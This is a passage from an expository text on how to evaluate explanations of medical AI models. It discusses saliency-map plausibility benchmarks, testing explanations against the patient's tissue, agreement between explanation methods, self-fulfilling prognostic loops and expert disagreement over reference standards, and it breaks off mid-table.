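Many studies measure how well a map matches an expert's outline of the disease. This comparison measures plausibility, because the outline shows where a doctor would look, not what the network used.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how well humans agree. Seven saliency methods then produced maps for the same X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the first outlines (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. The brightest point of its map fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

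The gap was largest for lung lesions, and small or irregular findings were generally the hardest. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's map had only 14 by 14 cells and was stretched to fit an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. The network recognized support devices, such as tubes, very accurately (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues explain why such a result is hard to interpret. Poor overlap can mean either that the network used the wrong part of the image and the map showed this faithfully, or that the network used the right part and the map was wrong. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) similarly object to treating an expert's outline as the true explanation, and add that one decision may have several equally valid explanations. They accept such comparisons in highly controlled settings,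 which would include a planted shortcut.

Experts also disagree about which maps are good. When the six neurosurgical trainees in the study by Jin and colleagues rated maps, their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also tested whether a plausible map is a sign of a correct diagnosis. For 12 of the 16 methods, plausibility scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have used them to spot an error.

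In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured overlap and faithfulness in the same experiment. Using 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, they trained one network normally and another to keep its explanation maps consistent when an image was flipped or cropped. The table shows the averages.

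| Measure | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Map's brightest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's weight in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but scores improved on one test of faithfulness and worsened on the other. Both changes were small compared with the variation between groups of patients, so the experiment gives no good evidence that faithfulness changed. Akter and colleagues also note that earlier work had predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as the choice of brain slice. If their networks did the same, a map that stayed mostly outside the tumour could have been more faithful than one that focused on it.

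Sadanandan and Behzadan also used overlap, but this evidence is less convincing than their experiment with grey squares. They report that no vision-language model's map placed more than 22% of its weight inside radiologists' outlines, while two ordinary X-ray classifiers, used as controls, passed the same protocol. But one control placed only 21% of its weight there. It passed because this was significantly more than shuffled maps would produce, not because its map was well focused.

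### An explanation that predicts the output

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) argues that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. It compares heatmaps to the first views of mitochondria under a microscope, which showed something like a striped jellybean but not how it produces energy. The paper defines an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, which someone can use to predict the model's output on new images.

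One paper borrows three criteria for a good explanation. It must be open to criticism, so that an experiment could contradict it. It must be hard to vary, so that replacing its details would ruin its predictions. And it must not depend on authority. "The model predicts survival well because a famous pathologist built it" fails because it describes nothing that the model does. Suppose a classifier for cows and camels responds to the background. "It distinguishes meadows from deserts" is a good explanation because anyone can test it with a picture of a cow in a desert, and replacing "meadows" with "airplanes" would ruin the explanation's predictions.

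Schirris and colleagues applied these ideas to an open-source model that predicts risk in bowel cancer. The model divides a microscope slide of tissue into small patches and combines them into one risk score. The team studied its scores for single patches. They put together an explanation from the developers' published analyses, according to which the model should give high scores to fast-growing or poorly organized tumour, tumour invading fat, and an aggressive border between the tumour and the supporting tissue, and low scores to well-organized tissue and organized groups of immune cells.

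Researchers built a slide viewer to test whether an explanation describes the model. It runs the model on whatever patch the user selects. The user finds a boundary between two kinds of tissue and moves the window across it in small steps, so that the feature being tested gradually enters the patch. The patches are real tissue without artificial holes, which avoids the main weakness of deletion tests. But tissue also leaves the patch on the other side, so the entering feature is not the only change.

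The results contradicted two parts of the explanation. The risk score rose when normal glands entered the patch, although it should have fallen, and the team often saw very high scores for glands elsewhere. In another region, the score rose when immune cells entered, but many other regions with immune cells got low scores, so that part of the explanation was unreliable rather than simply false. The results supported the claim about fat. The score rose from 6 to 11 as fat cells mixed with tumour cells came into view, and the team found this pattern very consistently.

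Checking a few chosen places can refute a claim, but it can't show how well a whole explanation predicts the model's scores. To test this, Schirris and colleagues selected 132 patches from 15 slides and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, describe the tissue in each. They then gave GPT-4o the description with one of four explanations and asked it to predict whether the risk model's score was high, medium-high, medium-low or low. One was the detailed explanation from the developers' analyses. Another was a coarse explanation that the team expected to work, in which tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. The other two were deliberately bad. One reversed the coarse explanation, and the other was nonsense in which a camel raises the score and a cow lowers it.

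The team reduced the predictions to high or low and calculated the AUROC, first for all patches and then for those with more extreme scores from the risk model.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 81 patches with clearer scores | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense (cows and camels) | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Inverted | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
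| Coarse (tumour raises, immune cells lower) | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Detailed | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

With the nonsense explanation, GPT-4o found no animals and essentially guessed. With the inverted explanation, it scored well below 0.5, which shows that it followed the text it received. If it had relied on its own knowledge of cancer, it would have done better than chance even with the wrong explanation.

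The near tie between the coarse and the detailed explanation is harder to interpret. By the team's criteria, it counts against the detailed one, since removing the fat and the aggressive border barely reduced predictive power. But the test may not have been sensitive enough to show a benefit from the details. Both explanations predict a high score for tumour, and the rise from 6 to 11 when fat appears makes no difference if both values count as high. GPT-4o may also have described the tissue poorly. The detailed explanation still included the claims that the sliding-window results had contradicted. Scoring a corrected version would have tested the method more directly, but Schirris and colleagues did not do this.

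An explanation can predict a model's output without describing how the model works. Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, call agreement with the outputs external fidelity and agreement with the model's actual reasoning internal fidelity. For example, tumour tissue often looks darker under the microscope because its cell nuclei are crowded together, so "tumour cells raise the score" would predict the output of a network that responded only to darkness. To find out whether the network responds to tumour cells or to darkness, a researcher would need to test it on patches that are dark but free of tumour. If the explanation is also supposed to be true of the patient, someone has to test the tissue itself.

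### What agreement between methods shows

When there is no correct answer to check an explanation against, a developer might run several explanation methods and trust what they agree on. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Annika Schuster and Florian Boge set out when this is reasonable. They start from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses give the same result, that result is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

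Before comparing methods, they would check each one by itself. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. If d is a measure of distance, a and b are two cases (each an input with the model's output) and E(a) and E(b) are their explanations, then

- if d(a, b) < ε, then d(E(a), E(b)) < δ
- if d(a, b) > ε′, then d(E(a), E(b)) > δ′

The same conditions apply to similar and different models. The four limits depend on the context, so someone has to choose them. Schuster and Boge also allow that two very different patients may sometimes deserve the same explanation, and offer a weaker version that only requires such cases to be rare.

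Existing methods have broken both rules. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map but not the network's predictions. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's example of nearly identical maps for two completely different predictions. In the scrambling test, Guided Backpropagation broke the second rule by producing the same map for a trained network and a random one.

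Methods that pass these checks should also agree with each other about the same model, and their explanations should differ between models. The second requirement is needed because two methods that both trace the outline of the heart will agree on every X-ray, whatever the network does.

Agreement is also weak evidence when methods share components. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, so it is hardly an independent check on either. Even methods that work differently can fail together. For all three versions of MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that scores from raw attention, two methods derived from it and Integrated Gradients all correlated negatively with the size of the change that each grey square produced. Relying on agreement among these four methods would not have protected a developer from error.

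Disagreement does not prove that a method is wrong, either. For example, the two ways of calculating Shapley values gave blood pressure different shares because they measured different things. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same goal.

They present their criteria as necessary but accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They report no experiments of their own and do not establish how strongly agreement correlates with correctness. They suggest measuring this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known, such as those where a researcher has planted the shortcut.

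## Testing an explanation with further experiments on the patient's tissue

A developer can show that a classifier responds to one part of a microscope slide without knowing what that part contains. To check whether a heatmap marks tumour, somebody has to examine the tissue. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021) set out a way to do this in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models* and tried it on bowel cancer.

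### From the image back to the tissue

The framework starts with a physical object, such as a thin slice of a patient's bowel. In the notation that Boge and Mosig use for it, a test has five steps:

1. A laboratory takes a sample s and labels it so that people can find it again.
2. A primary experiment, such as photographing the sample through a microscope, yields data x = E₁(s).
3. The model returns a label and an interpretable output, f(x) = (y, h). For example, y is "cancer" and h is a heatmap.
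4. A researcher states a hypothesis H that connects h with the sample, such as "the highlighted areas contain tumour".
5. The laboratory carries out secondary experiments E₂(s, h), E₃(s, h) and so on, whose results can contradict H.

By this definition, the explanation is the hypothesis, not the heatmap. The framework works because the hypothesis is about the tissue rather than the image, so it can be tested with data the model did not have. A pathologist checking whether the highlighted pixels look like tumour can only look again at the same image. But tumour cells carry mutations, so if the highlighted tissue is tumour, a laboratory that cut out those areas with a laser and sequenced their DNA should find more mutations there than elsewhere in the slice.

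In the basic version of the framework, the label and the map can come from separate calculations. Schuhmacher and colleagues consider a stricter version much stronger. In this version, the model first calculates the map h from the image and then the label y from h alone, so the label cannot depend on anything the map leaves out.

Boge and Mosig imagine a network that produces two maps of a slice of lung, one marking tumour and the other marking tar deposits. They suggest that if both appear, one could hypothesize that smoking or another source of tar caused the cancer. Chemical tests could confirm that tar is present, but they would not show that it caused this patient's tumour.

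### Infrared images of bowel cancer

Pathologists usually dye tissue with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which makes tumour visible under an ordinary microscope. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead used an infrared microscope, which measures each point of undyed tissue at 427 wavelengths to record its chemical characteristics. Nobody can read such an image by eye, but the measurement leaves the tissue slice unaltered, so a laboratory can dye it afterwards.

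The study used 100 samples with tumour and 100 without, from 190 patients. It used half for training, a quarter to choose the final version of the network and a quarter for testing, with no patient in more than one group.

The network gives each pixel an activation between 0 and 1 and calculates the cancer score from the average activation across the tissue. Training raised this score for images with cancer and lowered it for images without. The score is highest when between 5% and 95% of the tissue is active. Without the upper limit, the network could have labelled images correctly by activating every pixel in the cancer images. Nobody marked the tumour's outline in the training images, so the network had to find structures that only the cancer images contained.

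This design follows the stricter version of the framework. The model uses the map to calculate the label, so the map almost certainly describes what the label depends on. The design still does not explain why a particular pixel lights up.

Schuhmacher and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the map's active areas correspond to tumour and the tissue associated with it. They dyed three slices from the test group with H&E, and a pathologist outlined both kinds of tissue. The team then calculated the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the active and outlined regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. All three slices scored above 0.5, which the team calls good agreement.

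The active areas consistently lay inside the pathologist's outlines. When a map lies wholly inside an outline, a Dice score of 0.5 means that the map covers a third of the outlined area, so the network may have missed a good deal of tumour. The team attributes part of the gap to the outlines, because the slides used for infrared microscopy give poorer H&E images and the pathologist deliberately included supporting tissue that may contain no tumour cells.

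Whether the hypothesis passed depends on its wording. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions*, a press release about the 2022 journal version, states the hypothesis as activation corresponding "exactly to the tumour regions". The three slices contradict that version but support the weaker claim that active areas lie within tumour or associated tissue. The team did not say what score would have refuted the hypothesis, although Boge and Mosig later required that a testable hypothesis be precise enough for researchers to tell when it fails.

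The test was also not fully independent of the training. A pathologist had used H&E slices to choose the areas that the training images came from, each slightly more than a millimetre across and containing at least 20% tumour-related tissue. Locating the tumour within such an area is a finer task, but the test relied on the same stain and the same kind of judgement. Sequencing the cut-out tissue, which Schuhmacher and colleagues propose but did not do, would have been more independent.

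They also trained a version of the network on 100,000 ordinary H&E images. They note that the dye cannot serve as a secondary experiment for this version, because the network's input was already the dyed image. They still compared the maps with a pathologist's outlines on three more slides and got an average Dice score of 0.58. A post-hoc heatmap method applied to another network scored 0.54. These scores are close to those from the infrared slices but are weaker evidence about the tissue.

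### How much a test can show

Schupbach's measure of explanatory power, which distinguished the two hypotheses about lemon juice, can quantify such differences. It is the difference between P(H | E) and P(H | not E), divided by their sum.

Suppose a heatmap highlights part of a slide. Hypothesis H is that this part contains tumour, and the rival hypothesis is that it is merely bright. Each has a probability of 0.5 before any test.

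A laboratory now applies a stain that picks out tumour cells, and E is that the highlighted part takes up the stain. Say that E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if the rival is true. Then

- P(H | E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9
- P(H | not E) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

and the explanatory power is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

Alternatively, a pathologist looks at the original image again, and E is the finding that the highlighted part looks like tumour. Bright tissue could easily look suspicious too, so E might have a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.8 under the rival.

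| Test | P(E) if H is true | P(E) if the rival is true | P(H \| E) | P(H \| not E) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Second look at the same image | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

If the hypothesis is true, a favourable result is equally likely in both rows. But a favourable stain raises the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 90%, while a favourable second look raises it only to 53%, because that result is almost as likely if the rival hypothesis is true.

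Boge and Mosig also set conditions for ruling out a rival hypothesis. Both hypotheses must account for the earlier evidence. They must also compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting one removes the other's explanatory power. H should explain the new result almost perfectly, and the rival should explain the absence of that result almost perfectly. In the example, the rival's power to explain an unfavourable result is 0.8 for the stain and 0.17 for the second look.

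Some researchers still present a second look at the same images as confirmation of an explanation. *Nurr1 deficiency orchestrates a coupled liver–gut pathological axis* (2026) describes a classifier for liver scarring that used tissue slices dyed with Sirius Red, which colours collagen, the main material of scars. The classifier's Grad-CAM heatmaps lay over the collagen deposits, and the study presents this as confirmation that the classifier is biologically interpretable. But the dye had already made the collagen stand out, so a classifier that responded to uneven dyeing could have produced similar maps. Measuring collagen in the same tissue without the dye would help to show whether the classifier was responding to collagen or to uneven dyeing.

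### Agreement with a known mechanism

A heatmap can also closely match established biology without testing it, as in research on microsatellite instability, a property of some bowel cancers that helps doctors predict whether immune therapy will work. Healthy cells correct copying errors in their DNA, but in these tumours the repair genes are defective. Errors therefore build up in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites, some of which are inside genes. The damaged genes can produce abnormal proteins. The immune system reacts to these proteins, and immune cells gather in the tumour in a distinctive pattern.

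In 2023, Wagner and colleagues published a network that recognizes such tumours from slides accurately enough for clinical use. It produced eight heatmaps, which marked the kinds of tissue that the mechanism had led researchers to expect, including mucus-rich areas. Boge and Mosig do not count this agreement with prior knowledge as a test. A new prediction would have required a map that marked something unexpected. If the maps had marked an unusual type of blood vessel, for example, researchers could have checked whether such vessels were more common in unstable tumours from other patients.

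Experiments can still test the more modest claim that such maps mark what pathologists think they mark. In another 2023 study, by Niehues and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps of unstable tumours tended to mark poorly formed glands and supporting tissue full of immune cells. Boge and Mosig suggest staining the highlighted areas for particular immune cells, or cutting them out and measuring their gene activity or proteins. If the immune cells were missing, the pathologists would have misread the map. If they were present, the pathologists' reading would be right, but nobody would have learned anything new about the disease.

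Boge and Mosig also propose using such findings to design the next model, though they call this proposal speculative. Separate programs would first locate the tumour, supporting tissue, immune cells and glands, and a classifier would use only these. A laboratory could then check the reasons for an individual patient's result, for example when slides come from a hospital that prepares them differently.

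### The caffeine hypothesis

Boge and Mosig's best example of an explanation that goes beyond the model is the link between caffeine and drug compounds that act on two proteins. These proteins are monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and a receptor for adenosine. The original study, *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features* (Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath, 2021), had 52 compounds known to act on both and 5,498 recorded as acting on only one.

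Their model, a collection of decision trees, had an accuracy of 95%, averaged equally over both groups. When they applied it to compounds for a different pair of proteins, its accuracy was 48%, no better than guessing. The model had therefore learned patterns specific to the first pair of proteins rather than to dual action in general.

For each dual-action compound that the model recognized, the team took the five structural features with the highest Shapley values, then kept the ten that appeared most often across these compounds. Each feature was a small group of atoms, but in many compounds the features together formed the structure of caffeine. In some others they marked part of a different ring, so caffeine was not the only structure associated with dual action.

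Caffeine was present in 27 of the 52 dual-action compounds and in 135 of the 5,498 others. So 17% of the compounds with caffeine had a recorded dual action, compared with 0.5% of those without. Anyone who thought to check caffeine could have found this by counting, and the Shapley values gave chemists a reason to check it.

The model misclassified nearly all of the 135 compounds, which counts against the idea that caffeine alone produces the dual action. But Feldmann and colleagues warn that chemists may never have tested many of these compounds on both proteins, and they found published reports of weak activity against the second protein for 17 of them. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be correct predictions.

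Gaps in the data could also have made caffeine look more important than it is. Chemists who knew that caffeine derivatives act on one of the proteins may have been more likely to test them on the other. Caffeine would then be common among the known dual-action compounds even if it made dual action no more likely. The earlier study of other caffeine derivatives, from 2008, confirms that such compounds can act on both proteins, but it does not rule out that chemists tested them more often.

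Boge and Mosig propose an experiment that could separate the two accounts. Chemists would test a large, varied group of compounds containing caffeine, and a similar group without it, on both proteins. If caffeine causes the dual action, that action should be more common in the caffeine group. If the pattern came from selective testing, the difference should disappear.

Lamens and Bajorath (2023), in *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, looked for small changes to a compound that make a model assign it to a different class. These changes show what the model responds to. They could also allow more precise experiments, since a chemist could make the altered compound and test whether the proteins respond as the model predicts.

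### Failed and passed tests

Suppose a heatmap marks an area as tumour and the stain shows none there. The network may have relied on something other than tumour, or it may have relied on tumour elsewhere in the slice and the heatmap misrepresents this. The hypothesis may have been too crude, if the network responds to changes in the tissue around a tumour. The laboratory may also have made an error, such as misaligning the stained image with the original.

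Schuhmacher and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in the areas that the pathologist outlined but the network left inactive. Either the network missed tumour or the outline was too large, and the Dice score is the same in both cases. Finding out whether the network or the map is wrong requires experimenting on the model, as Schirris and colleagues did with their slide viewer.

A passed test can also be misleading. Under the basic version of the framework, a vendor could combine a program that maps tumour accurately with a classifier that bases its diagnosis on which hospital's scanner made the image. Every stain would confirm that the map marks tumour, but the diagnosis would not depend on the map. The stricter version prevents this by requiring the diagnosis to come from the map.

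Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, say that clinical trust requires an explanation to be both faithful to the model and consistent with established pathology. An explanation can meet both requirements without an experiment on the patient's tissue.

### Experiments since 2024

Researchers had rarely run such experiments when Boge and Mosig wrote in 2024. At least two groups have since compared a model's maps with new measurements of the tissue. Both used spatial transcriptomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at known positions in a slice.

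*Spatial transcriptome reveals histology-correlated immune signature learnt by deep learning attention mechanism* (Ng, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on slides from 335 patients with ovarian cancer to predict how long they would survive. In 42 patients from another source, the network predicted five-year survival with an AUROC of 0.73. The team then compared gene activity in tumours with high and low scores and picked the set of immune genes that differed most. If the network had learned to detect this immune activity, its attention should be strongest where those genes are active.

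They tested this on two other tumours. Within the tumour areas, the correlations between attention and gene activity were 0.31 and 0.24. The team had chosen the genes using other patients, so the prediction could have failed, and this was a real test of the kind Boge and Mosig ask for. But the relationship is weak, with attention accounting for about 10% of the variation in how the points rank for gene activity in one tumour and 6% in the other. The p-values are tiny because each tumour supplied many points, but there were only two tumours. Ng and colleagues suggest that the network predicts survival by detecting specific immune activity, which a correlation cannot establish.

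Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026), in *Do Foundation Models See Biology?*, ran a larger comparison on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They trained models to predict genetic alterations in the tumour from the output of each of six networks that convert image patches into numbers. Five of these networks had been trained on pathology slides and one on everyday photographs. They then made attention maps for 18 samples with gene measurements at about 69,000 points, and compared the 10% of points with the most attention to the 10% with the least.

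Sets of genes that work together, such as those for DNA repair or cell division, were on average 0.33 standard deviations more active at high-attention points than at low-attention points. If the values are normally distributed, a random high-attention point would show higher activity than a random low-attention point about 59% of the time. For single genes, the difference was 0.055 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 52% of the time, close to chance.

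The network trained on photographs produced the smoothest maps but had the weakest link to these gene sets, 0.16 standard deviations compared with an average of 0.36 for the pathology networks. A smooth map is therefore weak evidence that a model has found relevant biology. Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to what the maps marked. Two of the pathology networks, GigaPath and H-Optimus-1, predicted the alterations about equally well in patients from another source, with average AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.74, but GigaPath's attention was higher where genes typical of neurons were active, while H-Optimus-1's was lower there.

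Srikanthan and colleagues call their method hypothesis-free because they measured 87 gene signatures without predicting which ones would match. This makes it better suited to suggesting explanations than to refuting them. Some of the models had also learned little. For one alteration, none of the six networks scored above 0.55 in the original patients when predicting that alteration alone.

The team acknowledges that the matches may be correlations arising from the tissue's visible structure. For example, a model might assign high attention to crowded cells that also have active cell-division genes, even if it has learned nothing about the alteration it is supposed to predict. Removing the high-attention patches would show whether the prediction depended on them. To find out whether it depended on the biology and not just on the crowding, researchers would need to compare equally crowded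 areas that differ in gene activity.

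## Why clinical reality seldom settles whether an explanation was right

Few hospitals will stain or sequence tissue to test an explanation, but most learn what happened to many of their patients. If a system warns of kidney failure and attributes it to a drug, later kidney failure makes the explanation seem right but mainly tests the warning, and may not test even that well.

### Right outcomes and wrong reasons

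One published model distinguished adrenal cancer from other cancers by the microbial DNA in tumour samples. The feature with the most weight was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, checked the raw counts and found that none of the 79 adrenal tumours had any DNA assigned to this virus. The patients did have adrenal cancer, so comparing the model's answers with their diagnoses would not have shown that the reason was false.

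Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence* that a model can reach the same correct output for different reasons. A picture of a cow in a desert can help show whether an animal classifier relies on the cow or on its usual background. Similarly, a patient with the disease but without the shortcut could help show which of the two a diagnostic model relies on. But clinicians can't find such patients on demand, and in ordinary patients the sign of disease and the shortcut often occur together.

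A wrong prediction doesn't refute the reason either. Suppose a system gives a patient a 30% risk of a heart attack because of high blood pressure, and the patient stays well. At that risk, 70 of every 100 such patients should stay well.

### The outcome nobody sees

Explanations of treatment recommendations compare a patient's outcome with treatment to the outcome without it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) calls these Y₁ and Y₀. Suppose a system recommends radiotherapy for a woman with end-stage cancer because her tumour is growing fast, and fast-growing tumours respond better. She has the treatment and is alive six months later. If she would have lived that long anyway, radiotherapy did not save her, but nobody can observe her Y₀. Whether the treatment kept her alive is a counterfactual question,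 the highest of Pearl's levels.

A randomized trial can show that fast-growing tumours respond better on average, but it provides less information about her. Suppose 60 of 100 treated patients survive six months, compared with 50 of 100 untreated ones. Treatment may have saved ten patients and killed none, or it may have saved 50 and killed 40 who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities produce the same totals, so the chance that treatment saved a particular survivor could be anywhere from one in six to five in six. The chance is one in six if doctors know that radiotherapy never kills anyone within six months, but they can't learn that from the trial's totals.

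### Predictions that change the outcome

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a hypothetical example from radiotherapy to show how a harmful model can appear successful. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth. It then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. These are the wrong patients to treat, because it is the fast-growing tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

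The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Withholding treatment causes 20 of the 80 deaths in that group. These additional deaths improve the model's score and make the explanation "poor prognosis because the tumour grows fast" look better supported than before.

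*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. In its example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next patient.

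If a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure, doctors may give fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent it. The warning then counts as a false alarm, and the reason given for it looks wrong, even if both were right.

Sometimes acting on a prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died of brain damage may instead die because doctors, expecting that death, switched off the ventilator. Mertens (2024) argues in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* that such cases matter morally too. They also matter for explanations because, although the prediction was right, the death is no longer evidence about the brain damage.

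*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment, or trials that randomly choose which units or hospitals use a model. Such trials can show that using a model helps patients without showing that its explanations are true.

### When the reference standard is an opinion

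A reference standard is the test or judgement that researchers treat as the truth. For some diagnoses it is an expert's opinion, and experts can disagree about both the diagnosis and the reasons for it.

In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked 13 breast pathology experts whether ten biopsies contained atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. Under British guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with the kind of atypia studied has a further procedure and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years.

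The experts agreed 64.1% of the time. Their kappa was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were unanimous on two biopsies and split seven to six on two others. Some cited loss of polarity, a disturbance in how the cells line up, as a sign of atypia, while others cited it as a sign that atypia was absent. The experts would therefore have disagreed about whether an explanation that highlighted this feature was right.

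Two meetings raised agreement to 77.2%, though fewer experts took part. On one biopsy, the experts first favored atypia by ten to three, then rejected it by six to three. Follow-up could not settle whether atypia was present, because El Sheikh and colleagues had chosen only women whose later excision was benign and whose next mammogram was normal. Atypia is a warning sign that often isn't followed by cancer, so a benign result doesn't show that it was absent. Staining can't settle it either, since these lesions stain alike with or without atypia.

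The team deliberately picked difficult cases, and experts agree much more on clear ones. In *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, pathologists matched an expert consensus on 91% of invasive cancers but only 39% of biopsies with atypia.

The problem extends beyond pathology. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.085. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, ten doctors read the same heart tracings for signs of a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. Their kappa was 0.119, and 0.399 among the five emergency specialists. Doctors can look for this blockage with an angiogram, an X-ray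 of the arteries, though, instead of relying on a vote.

Expert disagreement also affects what models learn. Sylolypavan and colleagues had 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow rate how ill the patient was in the same 60 cases, using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The consultants' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.383. The team then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, and the models gave the six measurements different weights. A faithful explanation of one of these models might therefore reveal more about the consultant than about the illness. Some of the differences in weights may be due to chance, because each model was trained on only 60 cases.

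More data would not remove a bias that the experts share. *TRIAGE* warns that a model can appear accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces past clinical bias instead of detecting disease. For example, if doctors have long underdiagnosed a condition in women, a model that also underdiagnoses it will match the records.

### What counts as kidney injury

Experts can't check a prediction until they know how the predicted outcome is defined. Pierce and colleagues give 44 definitions of acute kidney injury, citing *Risk prediction models for acute kidney injury in adults* (Van Acker, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2021), but the text of that paper gives 53, from the 73 reports that stated a definition. Only five of the original studies included urine output. A later review of 150 models, *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2023), also found that definitions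 varied widely.

The most common definition of kidney injury in the earlier review was a rise in creatinine of at least 0.5 mg/dl or 25%. The international KDIGO standard requires a rise of 0.3 mg/dl within two days or 50% within a week, or low urine output. If a patient's creatinine goes from 0.8 to 1.05 mg/dl and stays there, it has risen by 0.25 mg/dl, or 31%. With normal urine output, this patient has kidney injury by the common definition but not by the KDIGO standard.

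Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal the problem. Van Acker and colleagues report that in one group of 19 such tests, only five used the same definition as the model's developers.

Pierce and colleagues therefore demand semantic transparency, which means that every term in a system's input or output has an unambiguous meaning. This requirement, which they call non-negotiable, also covers how programmers translate a definition into code. For example, KDIGO counts low urine output "during 12 h". A programmer could require low output in each of the twelve hours, or a total below 6 ml per kilogram of body weight. A patient who passes almost nothing for eleven hours and a normal amount in the twelfth has kidney injury only under the second reading.

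Without such definitions, the relation an explanation describes is too vague to be right or wrong. Suppose a system attributes a patient's risk of kidney injury to the antibiotic trimethoprim. This drug reduces the kidneys' secretion of creatinine, so the level in the blood can rise without any kidney damage. The explanation may be true if "kidney injury" means a rise in creatinine, and false if it means damaged kidneys. Observing the patient can't show whether the explanation is right if nobody knows which definition the developers used.

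Even a clear definition of a condition isn't enough to settle whether an explanation is right. Kidney injury after heart surgery and kidney injury from muscle breakdown can meet the same definition but develop in different ways, so an explanation that is right about one may be wrong about the other.

### Error or discovery

These obstacles matter most when an explanation contradicts current medicine. If a model predicts survival well, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on something doctors consider irrelevant, either the model has picked up an error in the data or the doctors have missed something.

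Suppose that 5% of such novel claims are true. A follow-up study supports a true claim 80% of the time and wrongly supports a false one 5% of the time. After one supportive study, the probability that the claim is true is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 46%

The study makes the claim nine times as probable, but the claim is still more likely false than true. The table shows the results of applying different rules to 1,000 such claims, of which 50 are true.

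| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
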